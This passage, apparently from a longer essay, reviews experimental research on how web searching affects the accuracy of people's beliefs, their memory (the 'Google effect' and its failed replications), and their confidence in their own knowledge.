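To measure whether searching leads people to the right answer, researchers ask questions with known answers and compare people's replies before and after a search, or with and without one. Surveys of trust in online information don't measure this. Most of these researchers tell people to search, so their results show how often people who look find and accept the right answer, but not how often people look without being told to. In Malawi, the main problem was how rarely people looked.

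### Health questions

Lau and Coiera (2008), in *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, asked 227 students at an Australian university six health questions each, such as whether vitamin C helps prevent colds. The students answered, rated their confidence, searched for about six minutes and answered again. The search engine they used covered only three good medical sources. Lau and Coiera left out cases where a student had not searched or still had no answer afterwards, which probably makes searching look a little more helpful than it was.

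That left 928 cases. Students corrected 237 wrong answers and abandoned 44 right ones, which raised the number of right answers from 568 (61%) to 761 (82%). The table counts an answer as confident if the student was "confident" or "very confident".

| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 350 | 727 |
| Right but unsure | 208 | 34 |
| Wrong and confident | 199 | 137 |
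| Wrong but unsure | 154 | 30 |
| No confidence rating | 17 | 0 |

Confident errors fell from 21% of all answers (199) to 15% (137) after students searched. Wrong answers as a whole fell more steeply, from 360 to 167, so the share of them that students were confident in rose from 55% to 82%. Confident answers also became more reliable, with 64% right before the search and 84% right after it.

The errors that remained after searching were harder to catch because students were less likely to doubt them. They doubted 154 of their 360 errors before searching, but only 30 of 167 afterwards. Lau and Coiera then showed the students how earlier participants had answered. The students changed 34% of the answers they were unsure of and only 6% of those they were confident in. Most of these confident answers were right, so there was less reason to change them.

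The 360 wrong answers before the search include 147 "don't know" responses. After searching, students reached the right answer in 120 of those 147 cases (82%), compared with 117 of the 213 cases where they had given a definite wrong answer (55%). This split is rough because one of the paper's tables doesn't agree with the others, but it suggests that, even when everyone searches, people who don't know an answer are more likely to find the right one than people who believe a wrong one.

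### Symptoms

People who feel ill often don't have a yes-or-no question to search for. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave each of 5,000 American adults one of 48 short descriptions of a health problem and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. People listed the three most likely causes and chose how urgently to seek care, from waiting for the problem to pass to calling an ambulance. They then searched the internet however they liked, for an average of 12 minutes, and answered again.

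The share of people who listed the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0% after they searched the internet. The share who correctly judged whether the problem needed care within a day was 74.5% before searching and 74.1% after. Average confidence stayed at 3.8 out of 5. Doctors who read the same cases without using the internet got 96% of the diagnoses and 91% of the urgency judgements right.

The next table uses both papers' counts to work out how many wrong answers people corrected and how many right answers they gave up.

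| Task | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Coiera's health questions | 61% | 66% | 8% | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 19% | 11% | 54% |
| Urgency | 75% | 24% | 9% | 74% |

People corrected a larger share of their errors about urgency than about diagnosis, but their urgency judgements were no more accurate overall. They had started with three-quarters of those judgements right, so they had far more right answers to change to wrong ones than errors to correct. For the same reason, Lau and Coiera's students did not improve on whether a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk, which 89% had got right from memory. But on vitamin C and colds, the share who were right rose from 20% to 61%.

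Neither study had a control group that reconsidered its answers without searching. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, so the gains may not all come from the search.

Diagnosing an illness by searching is harder than checking a fact. Someone who wants to know whether mosquitoes can transmit HIV can type in the question and recognise the answer, but a list of symptoms may match dozens of illnesses, and choosing between them takes some knowledge of which details matter. People over 40 and people in poor health, who have probably seen more illness, did better at diagnosis. After searching, 85% of people kept their original diagnosis, and Levine and Mehrotra suggest that some were looking for support for their first idea. Researchers have since given people AI assistants for similar tasks.

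### Checking the news

Common advice for avoiding false stories is to look a story up. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality websites, usually within three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. They asked members of the public whether each article's main claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. They encouraged some people to search online before answering, and in the fifth experiment required it.

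Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in all five experiments. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of people who rated a story as true.

| Experiment | Comparison | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, but months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
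| 4 | As in 2, with stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Separate groups, with searching required | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, this meant that about 36% of people, rather than about 30%, believed a false story. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected a false story changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed theirs to "false". Lau and Coiera's students had mostly moved in the other direction, from wrong answers to right ones.

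Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, although the gains in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. So part of the effect seems to be that searching makes people more willing to believe whatever they have just read. Whether searching leaves them better informed depends on how many of the stories they check are false. If someone checked 100 stories and 10 were false, they would believe about two more true stories and 0.7 more false ones, going by the second experiment's figures. If 40 were false, they would believe about 1.3 more true stories and 2.8 more false ones. People probably look up stories that seem doubtful, so the stories they check may include a larger share of false ones than the news they usually read.

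The evidence on false stories is fairly good, but fact-checkers often disagreed about how to rate them. Aslett's team repeated the analysis using only stories whose rating would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The results were still in the same direction, but in two of the four experiments they were no longer statistically significant.

### When reliable pages are scarce

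In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's Google results. About 38% of people who looked up a false story found at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true story. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false story than people who hadn't searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were as likely to believe it as people who hadn't searched. A reliable site may carry nothing about a particular claim, especially a new one, and fact-checkers never examine most false stories.

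A *data void* is a search that returns few reliable pages, so poor ones fill the top of the list. Unusual wording can lead people into one. One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable outlets were covering food shortages but had no reason to call them an "engineered famine".

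The easiest way to check a story is to paste its headline into a search engine. About 9% of searches used the headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. They may also be easier to mislead for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that the bad results caused false beliefs. Researchers would have to assign search results at random to test that directly.

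Data voids are rare. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million searches that people had shared on social media, often to urge others to look something up. Google sometimes put a warning above results it suspected were unreliable, but in October 2023 it did so for only 301 of these searches. Robertson's team trained a model to find similar pages without warnings, and estimated that between 0.4% and 1.2% of the searches led to a low-quality data void. By September 2024 the warnings had disappeared, though many of the searches that had triggered them still returned poor sites.

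These searches aren't a sample of what people normally type, so the true rate could be higher or lower. An average is also a poor guide to the risk for someone who has just read a false story. That person is much more likely than most to search for the story's phrases, and some publishers choose distinctive phrases because they know which results a search for them will return.

### The order of the results

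People may miss good pages further down the search results. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, cite figures from February 2017 showing that 62% of clicks went to the first three results.

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on whether the order of search results can change votes (reprinted in Epstein 2023 with testimony to the US Senate). In one, 2,100 Americans read about the two candidates in a past Australian election, said whom they would vote for, and then looked up the candidates on an imitation search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw the pages favouring one candidate first, another saw those favouring the other first, and a third saw a mixture.

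Epstein and Robertson reported that the biased order increased support for the favoured candidate by 37.1%. Of the 1,400 people who saw a biased order, 701 supported the favoured candidate beforehand and 961 afterwards, a rise of about 19 percentage points, from 50% to 69%. Support rose by 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and by 19.3% among those who knew more. In a similar experiment with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, it rose by 10.6%. These voters knew the candidates well and were hearing about them from other sources too.

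Epstein and colleagues later repeated the American experiment using the 2015 British election, and support for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%. A warning that the results favoured one candidate cut the increase to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result showing which candidate it favoured cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect entirely. In *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested topics other than elections on people who said they had no strong beliefs about them. Support for the favoured side rose by 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people choose to be gay.

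These experiments show that the order of search results can affect opinions, at least right after a single search. They don't show that any real search engine ranks candidates this way or that the change lasts until polling day. They also don't measure accuracy, because there is no right answer about whom to vote for.

In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) asked 197 people to search for information about vaccination for ten minutes, then tested their knowledge with 14 true-or-false questions. One group used ordinary Google. The others used versions in which none, four, six, eight or all of every ten results came from anti-vaccination sites, and those results appeared first.

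People who got more anti-vaccination results answered fewer questions correctly and feared side effects more. Only the group that got no such results did reliably better than the group using ordinary Google. The position of the results also mattered. When four in ten results were against vaccination, they accounted for 52% of the pages people opened. Each group had only about 30 to 45 people, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

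People had some sense of which pages were good. They could click "like" or "dislike" on each result, and 83% of their ratings of pages from reliable sites were likes, but so were 65% of their ratings of anti-vaccination pages. Most people in every group also said they would recommend the information they had found.

### When searching corrects a false belief

In Japan, searching reduced belief in a widespread false claim. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked people to search until they were sure whether more than 20% of welfare recipients were Korean residents of Japan. The true figure was about 1.7%. After searching, 25.6% believed the false claim, compared with 37.9% of people who had searched for something else.

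Searching reduced belief in the claim most among people who disliked South Korea. About half of them believed it without searching, compared with 26% after searching. In a second experiment, with 2,189 people, searching reduced belief again, even when Kobayashi's team told people to look for information they would agree with. However, people who had searched felt slightly colder towards Koreans, probably because they had come across hostile pages.

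The Japanese claim was easy to check because it contained a number that the government's published welfare statistics contradict. The most useful pages people found were mostly neutral and factual. Many reliable sites had also covered the pandemic by the time of *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people who watched misleading videos about it found them somewhat less credible after searching. Aslett's stories, by contrast, were often new and written in terms that only unreliable sites used.

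People can start with a clear question and still reach the wrong answer. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), 89% of people answered a health question about melatonin correctly, but only 42% were right about antioxidants and 33% about traction. Those figures combine people who used ordinary search results with people who had AI help. People who saw an AI-written overview were less likely to be right than those who saw ten plain links.

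It is less certain that a firm belief stops people from learning from a search. Lau and Coiera's students corrected fewer of their definite errors than of their "don't know" answers, and most of Levine and Mehrotra's participants kept their first diagnosis. But the Japanese participants who seemed most inclined to believe the false claim learned the most. Kobayashi's team didn't ask how sure they were, so they may not have believed it firmly. Someone who dislikes Koreans but has never thought about welfare statistics might guess that the claim is true and give it up easily, as many of Graham's respondents did with their wrong answers. Knowing something about a subject can also protect people from bad results, as it seems to have done for voters who knew the candidates.

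Better searching might also help. Aslett's participants got little guidance beyond encouragement to search. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) gave one group instructions for checking claims and left them to find and weigh the evidence themselves. Ten days later, this group was much better at judging claims they had not seen before than people who had only read unrelated news. But the team added the searching group later and did not randomly assign people to it alongside the others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the result holds up, teaching people which words to type and which sites to open could prevent some of the harm that Aslett's team found.

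## Does having a search engine change what people remember?

In most of the search experiments, people answered soon after seeing their search results, so those studies measured how accurate people were with help. Search engines could also make people less accurate without help, if people stop memorising facts they expect to find again. Psychologists have studied this possibility using the theory of transactive memory, which was first developed to describe couples.

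### Couples, teams and search engines

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people who live or work together divide what they need to remember, an arrangement he called transactive memory. In an example from Science (2011), a husband relies on his wife to remember important dates, and she relies on him for the names of distant friends and relatives, so neither has to learn both.

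Suppose a household needs 200 such facts and each partner can remember 100. If both learn the same 100, together they can answer only half the questions. If they split the list, they can answer all of them together, though each can still answer only half alone. This works only if each knows which facts the other has learned and how reliable the other is. If she wrongly assumes that he is keeping track of the cousins, neither of them will know those facts.

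The internet is an unusual partner. It has something on nearly every subject, so people hardly need to work out whom to ask, and it is available at any hour. It doesn't depend on its users for anything, so they have no share of their own to keep up, while the husband has to keep learning names because his wife counts on him. Its reliability is also harder to judge than a spouse's. After twenty years of marriage most people know which subjects their partner knows little about, but a search engine can answer one question well and return mostly unreliable pages for the next.

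Relying on a partner's memory or a shopping list is cognitive offloading, which means using something outside your own head to spare mental effort. People have long worried that offloading weakens memory. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, Plato wrote that Socrates feared writing would make people ignorant because they would no longer have to memorise anything.

### Four experiments with students

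In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published four experiments on whether people treat computers as this kind of partner. The participants were students at Harvard and Columbia, and none of the tasks involved using a search engine.

The first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Students answered 16 easy and 16 hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each set, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. People identify a word's colour more slowly when its meaning distracts them, so a delay on "Google" or "modem" would suggest that the students were already thinking of computers. After the hard questions, they took an average of 712 milliseconds for computer words and 591 for other words, a gap of 121 milliseconds. After the easy questions,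 the gap was 44 milliseconds.

In the second experiment, about 60 students read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and the rest believed it would erase it. Students who expected the statements to be erased later wrote down about 12 of the 40 from memory, compared with about 8 for those who expected them to be saved. This difference only just reached statistical significance. Asking some students in each group to try to remember the statements had no effect.

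In the third experiment, 28 students typed 30 statements. After each one, a message said that the computer had erased it, saved it, or saved it in a folder with a name like "Facts" or "Items". The students then had to spot which statements the researchers had slightly altered. They judged 93% correctly after an "erased" message and 85% to 88% after a "saved" message. They were better at remembering that the computer had saved a statement than that it had erased one, but they could name the right folder only 23% of the time.

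The fourth experiment compared memory for facts with memory for where to find them. Students typed statements that the computer put into folders, then had ten minutes to write down as many as they could. They recalled 23% of the statements. When asked questions such as which folder held the statement about the ostrich, they were right 49% of the time. The blog cogsci.nl likens this to comparing scores on a multiple-choice test with scores on open questions, because there were only a few folders to choose from. Blind guessing would have been right about a fifth of the time. The folder questions also reminded students of each statement, while the recall task gave no reminders.

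Sparrow's team also counted how often students remembered both things, only one, or neither.

| Share of all statements | Named the right folder | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the statement | 17% | 11% |
| Did not recall it | 30% | 38% |

Sparrow and her colleagues concluded that people remember where to find a fact when they have forgotten the fact. The table gives that idea little support. Students named the right folder for about 61% of the statements they recalled (17 out of 28) and 44% of those they had forgotten (30 out of 68). If they had been remembering the folder instead of the statement, the second figure should have been higher. They probably remembered both the statement and its folder when a statement caught their attention.

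### Repeating the colour-naming experiment

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They generally chose each paper's first experiment with a statistically significant result, so they repeated only the colour-naming task from Sparrow's paper. They tested 104 people and, when they found no reliable effect, another 130.

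The effect sizes here are correlation coefficients, which are 0 when there is no effect and 1 at most. The original effect was 0.37. In the first round of the replication it was 0.11, and in both rounds together it was 0.05, which could easily be chance. The replication had about an 81% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

Sparrow's team had not answered requests for the original materials, so Camerer's team rebuilt the task from the published description. After the results were out, Sparrow objected that her students had memorised a new six-digit number before every word, while people in the replication had kept one number in mind for a whole series. The replication had also shown each word more than once. She added that the computer words from her 2006 experiment were out of date by the time of the replication, and recommended testing new ones, mainly about phones.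 Camerer's team thought it implausible that the number task explained the failure, but could not rule it out.

*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020), a later replication in Berlin, took up these objections. Hesselmann gave people a new number before every word, never repeated a word, and used newer words such as "WhatsApp" and "hotspot". He tested 117 people but analysed 89, because he decided afterwards to leave out those over 44 to match the original participants, who were students. People were 71 milliseconds slower on computer words after easy questions and 4 milliseconds faster after hard ones, the opposite of what Sparrow's team had found. The results were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, or nine times more likely with all 117 people included.

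Hesselmann also asked what people normally did when they faced a hard general knowledge question. Of those who replied, 73% said they looked it up online, and the colour-naming results were much the same for them. People can evidently rely on the internet without computer words distracting them. Hesselmann noticed that the 2011 paper's main evidence that hard questions made a difference came from comparing just four words (Google and Yahoo against Target and Nike), and that the paper did not explain why it chose them.

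*No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty on the 'Google effect'* (Shaw, 2022) also failed to replicate the colour-naming effect. The effect is probably absent or too small to matter, but it comes from only one of the four experiments, and the one least directly about memory. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the whole 2011 paper as "failed", but that outcome refers only to Camerer's test of the first experiment.

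### Repeating the memory experiments

Attempts to repeat the typed-trivia experiment have had mixed results. Researchers at a 2018 psychology conference described repeated failures to find that people remember erased statements better than saved ones, according to The Hechinger Report. A student thesis, *Googling to forget*, did not find the effect either, but its 20 participants were far too few to settle the question.

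In 2021 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz did find the effect, in two experiments, after a practice round in which people saw that the saved file was still there. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. Wegner's theory would predict this, since people shouldn't rely on a partner with a bad memory. According to McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, the Santa Cruz researchers wondered why people needed the practice round when Sparrow's students had not. Sparrow's students may simply have trusted the computer more. Most people have years of evidence that a search engine will work tomorrow, so the reliable version of the experiment is probably closer to daily life.

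There is less evidence on the third and fourth experiments. Kusuma's *Pengaruh Search Engine Effect terhadap Transactive Memory*, a partial replication done online in Indonesia, found a significant difference between memory for where statements were stored and other memory scores. This fits the fourth experiment, but it doesn't show that expecting to find a fact again causes people to forget it.

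### What people gain by saving

Saving one thing can make it easier to learn another. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, gave 50 students a printed list of ten words. The students studied the list, put it in a folder or a shredder, and then studied a second list. They recalled 3.9 words from the second list after saving the first, and 3.3 after shredding it. Benjamin Storm and a colleague had already found this benefit with computer files. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, it disappeared when students thought the saved file might not be there later.

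*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) repeated the finding and, in one of its three experiments, found that people remembered the saved words less well. Saving can therefore both help and harm memory, and paper produces at least the benefit. The psychologist Roddy Roediger told *Science* in 2011 that students had relied on books and encyclopedias in this way long before the internet.

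### Experiments with real searches

Experiments in which people search for information test this question more directly. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper with five experiments in which some people searched for a particular web page and others got the same text directly. The searchers did worse on a quiz about the text than people who were given it or who reached the page through a link. The researchers concluded that people store less in memory when they see how to find the information again. The effort of searching might also have distracted the searchers from the reading, although they only had to do a simple search for a page whose topic and website they already knew.

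The timing of a search also seems to matter. In another 2021 experiment, people who attempted a programming task before searching for help did better later than people who searched straight away, especially if they had programmed before. But when the same researchers let people choose, four out of five preferred to search first. UC Santa Cruz's *Study finds that the more you Google, the more likely you are to keep Googling* (2016) reports a study by Storm in which people who had used the internet to answer questions became more likely to use it again and less likely to rely on memory. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people could lose practice at recalling things they do know.

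### The 2024 meta-analysis

A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found what they call a moderate effect. Individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning a stronger "Google effect". An effect of 4.38 would put the average person in one group above practically everyone in the other, which is hard to believe.

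The studies measured such different things that it is unclear what the average describes. One tested smartphone-based memory training for older people, and another compared reading exams on screen and on paper. Gong and Yang sorted the studies into five types.

| Type of study | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort ("cognitive load") | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
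| People's confidence in their own memory and intelligence | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Other cognitive measures | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain scans and other physical measures | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

None of the five types is simply how much people remembered. The third is how people rate themselves, which can change while their memory stays the same. Gong and Yang also conclude that the effects are stronger on phones and among people who know less, but in their analysis only the region where the study took place explained a significant part of the variation.

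Gong and Yang included only published, peer-reviewed studies in English, so their findings may be skewed by *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out the rest. They judged the bias insignificant because the results looked fairly symmetrical on a *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's effect against its precision, on which missing studies tend to leave a gap on one side. Such a graph is hard to interpret when the studies differ this much, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that search engines make people forget.

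### From trivia to a population

Popular articles often call the problem "digital amnesia". McGill University traces the term to Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity firm whose surveys asked people whether they relied on their phones to remember things. Relying on a phone doesn't necessarily mean having a worse memory, and for many facts it is sensible. Someone who forgets the dialling code for Antarctica, one of Sparrow's trivia items, can find it in seconds. Their assisted accuracy is no lower, and may be higher if they use the effort they save to learn something else.

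Unaided accuracy could also rise, because a search engine changes how many facts people meet as well as how well they remember them:

facts remembered = facts met × share remembered

Sparrow's students remembered about 30% of the statements when they expected the computer to erase them, and about 20% when they expected it to save them. Suppose search engines have the same effect in daily life. Someone who comes across 100 facts a month without a search engine would remember 30. With one, they would remember 20 if they still came across 100 facts, 30 if they came across 150, and 40 if they came across 200. So the effect could be as large as Sparrow's team found, and people could still know more from memory than before.

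To show that search engines lower a population's unaided accuracy, researchers would have to find the effect for facts that people care about. They would also have to find it after months, since Sparrow's team tested students shortly after they typed the statements, and someone who looks up the same fact every week may eventually learn it. Finally, they would need evidence that people would otherwise have learned the facts they now look up, and many would not have. In Hesselmann's study, 9% of respondents said they usually left a hard question unanswered, and the share would presumably be higher without the internet.

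Finally, researchers would have to show that the loss is larger than the gain from meeting more facts. The most direct test would compare similar people with and without a search engine over several years, using questions they have to answer from memory. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing came closest to this, and it found a gain. After 18 months, students with uncensored access and encouragement to read foreign news knew more about censored events. But those students had few other ways to learn about the events, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to facts that people would once have memorised from a book or a teacher.

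## Does searching make people think they know more than they do?

Forgetting a fact does little harm if people know they have forgotten it, because they can look it up again. It does more harm if searching makes them think they know the fact themselves, or that they could answer other questions just as well without help. Adrian Ward, a doctoral student of Wegner's, tested whether searching has this effect in a 2013 dissertation, and several teams have studied it since. Most let some people search, keep others from searching, and then ask everyone how much they know.

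### Explaining unrelated things

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments, each with roughly 150 to 300 people. Participants started with questions that call for an explanation, such as why golf balls have dimples. Some searched the internet to confirm the details, while others used no outside source. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to questions on other subjects, such as how tornadoes form or why Swiss cheese has holes. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

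Looking up golf balls doesn't teach anyone about tornadoes, so the higher ratings can't reflect what people had found. Reading web pages wasn't the cause either, since people who reached the same page through a link did not become more confident. Ratings rose even when the search turned up nothing useful.

Fisher's team told people to "confirm the details" because it wanted them to have some idea of the answer already. So the effect may be weaker when people search for something completely unfamiliar.

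*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four later experiments that found the same inflated confidence. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Two of the experiments tested whether the pictures on web pages caused this, and they did not.

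Ease of searching may matter more. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, studied features such as the answer boxes Google shows above its links. People were more confident in their own knowledge when answers were easier to retrieve. In an earlier experiment by Hamilton and a colleague, people thought more highly of their own minds after searching on their own phone or laptop than on one of the laboratory's, perhaps because a familiar device is easier to use.

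These ratings alone cannot show that anyone was overconfident, because the researchers did not check them against a test. Fisher, Adam Smiley and Tito Grillo did test people, in the five experiments where searchers remembered less of a text than people who were given it. The searchers were at least as confident as the other group that they had learned the material, so their confidence was further from their scores. *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments* (Flanagin and Lew, 2022) summarises the team's explanation that people who think they already know something make less effort to memorise it.

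### Predicting a score without Google

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with a total of 1,917 people. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either with Google or from memory, and then rated their own minds on statements such as "I am proud of my memory". The people with Google got more answers right. They also rated their memory higher, even though they could look up the answers.

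In the next two experiments, people predicted their scores on a second test, to be taken without Google. Those who had used Google on the first test expected to do better than those who had not. In the third experiment both groups took the second test, and the people who had used Google did no better than the others. They had made the same mistake as the invented Ana after she used her phone.

Ward's fourth experiment tested whether Google users behave like people who have done well on their own. Some people answered without Google and were then falsely told that they had got eight out of ten right. Those who believed the score were as confident in their memory as the Google users, and those who did not believe it were about as confident as people who had received no score. But those who believed it may have already thought well of their memory, so this comparison is weaker than one between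 randomly assigned groups.

The effect also depended on how hard the questions were. Using Google on easy questions made no difference to how people rated themselves, presumably because they knew the answers anyway. On questions of medium difficulty, it raised both their ratings and their predictions. On hard questions, it raised their predictions for equally hard questions but not their ratings. Ward thinks the effect is strongest when people feel they know an answer but can't recall it, because finding it on Google then seems to prove them right.

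### Why Google and Wikipedia differed

Ward's last experiment recorded people's opinions and also their mistakes about where answers had come from. People answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with Wikipedia, where a link took them straight to the relevant article. They then saw the 50 questions mixed with 20 new ones and said for each whether they had answered it from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia users and were more likely to credit their own memory with an answer they had found online, according to *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022).

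Both groups could look up every answer, and the Wikipedia users did not even have to search, so access alone cannot explain the difference. It probably comes from how people found the answers. Google often shows the answer at the top of the page, where people can read it at a glance. Wikipedia readers have to find it in an article, and may later remember the article as well as the fact. People work out where a memory came from partly by what else they remember with it, and someone who read only the fact on Google has very little else to remember.

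However, the comparison does not isolate speed, because reading an article also takes more effort and exposes people to more text. Any of these differences could make the source easier to remember. Ward's sixth experiment tested speed more directly by delaying Google's results by 25 seconds. People who used this slow version were no more confident than people who had not used Google, and did not predict higher scores.

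A delay also gives people time to try to remember the answer and fail. In another of Ward's experiments, people who had to write down an answer before they searched were less confident, and predicted lower scores, than people who just searched. So the failed attempt may lower confidence, and speed may matter only because it lets people skip the attempt.

Two experiments by Flanagin and Lew, with 178 and 266 participants, support this interpretation. People worked through 15 trivia questions of medium difficulty and then predicted how they would score on a similar quiz without a search engine.

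| What people did | Score they predicted without help |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Searched at once | 73% |
| Thought for six seconds, then searched | 73% |
| Answered every question, then searched | 62% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Answered every question, then searched | 67% |
| Answered every question, then saw the answers | 65% |
| Answered every question and did nothing more | 64% |

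Making people think for six seconds did not change their predictions, but making them commit to an answer lowered those predictions by about 11 points, or half a standard deviation. In the second experiment, where everyone committed to answers, searching made no reliable difference to their predictions. It still raised their opinion of their memory, from 3.4 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

These results raise a doubt about what "inflated" confidence means. Coane and colleagues found that a hard general knowledge test lowers people's opinion of their own knowledge. People who answer Ward's questions from memory have just taken such a test, while people who use Google have avoided it. A gap between the groups could arise because searching raised one group's confidence, because the test lowered the other's, or both. Fisher's experiments are less open to this objection when the comparison group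 read the same explanations instead of struggling without them. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because someone who looks up everything never takes the test that would lower their confidence.

### Failures to find the effect

Some attempts to repeat these findings have failed. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, confirmed that people who search once are more likely to search again, but found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. They reported this in a short conference abstract that gives no sample size, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

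Lew and Flanagin (2024), in *The Influence of Feeling-of-Knowing on Metacognitive Processes in the Digital Media Environment*, tested Ward's explanation directly in two experiments, with 249 and 268 people. Participants first tried trivia questions and said how strongly they felt they knew the answers they couldn't recall. They then searched for those answers, received them without searching, or did neither. In both experiments, the three groups rated their own mental abilities about equally. In the second, searching also did not change the scores people predicted for themselves.

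Before searching, Lew and Flanagin's participants had admitted that they could not answer the questions. Ward had found that writing down an answer first reduces overconfidence, so these experiments tested the effect under conditions where it should be weak. They show that searching doesn't automatically make people overconfident, but they are weaker evidence about people who type a question into Google without stopping to think, as most do.

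In the second experiment, people who felt strongly that they knew the missing answers predicted a score of 72% on another quiz, compared with 52% for people who felt this only weakly. But Lew and Flanagin did not assign these feelings at random, so the people with stronger feelings may have known more trivia and been right to expect a higher score.

Other studies have found overconfidence, but not the spread to unrelated subjects that Fisher's team reported. Stephanie Pieschl let some of 184 people use the internet for one set of explanatory questions, then gave everyone a second, unrelated set. People who had the internet for a set wrote better answers to it but also overestimated those answers. Having had it for the first set did not affect how people judged themselves on the second. This makes the most surprising result from Fisher's team one of the less secure.

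### What the ratings mean

Someone who has just spent ten minutes searching may take "how well could you explain how tornadoes form?" to mean with a search engine, while someone who has been working from memory may take it to mean without one. Both could answer accurately and still give different ratings. The searcher's assumption is like that of a plumber who, asked how well she could fix a boiler, assumes she may use her tools. An article in The Psychologist on Fisher's experiments came close to this interpretation. After looking up the dimples on golf balls, its writer did not feel like an authority on American food, but did feel able to become knowledgeable about it with a phone in hand.

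In one experiment, Fisher's team tested whether searchers were thinking of knowledge in their heads or on their phones. They showed people pictures of brains with more or less activity and asked which looked most like their own brain would while they were answering questions. The searchers picked more active brains, which suggests that they were thinking of knowledge in their heads. A brain picture is a strange way to measure knowledge, though, and people who feel confident for any reason might choose a more active one.

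Ward's evidence is harder to explain away, because people were told that nobody could use Google on the second test. Even those who took "your knowledge" to include the internet would have had to leave it out of their prediction. The objection also doesn't apply to the experiment on Google and Wikipedia, in which people were asked where they had got answers, not how much they knew. *Too humble for words*, a philosophical paper on how much people rely on others' knowledge, cites further evidence that people rate their ability to answer factual questions without the internet more highly if the internet is available when they make the rating.

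Research suggests that people mistake other people's knowledge for their own even without using a search engine. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that people claim to understand a natural phenomenon better when they hear that scientists understand it. People also claim to understand it better when told that an explanation exists on the web, even if the researchers invented the phenomenon. The participants in these experiments did not look anything up. People may have confused their own knowledge with their community's long before the internet, and search engines may only have made the community's knowledge easier to reach.

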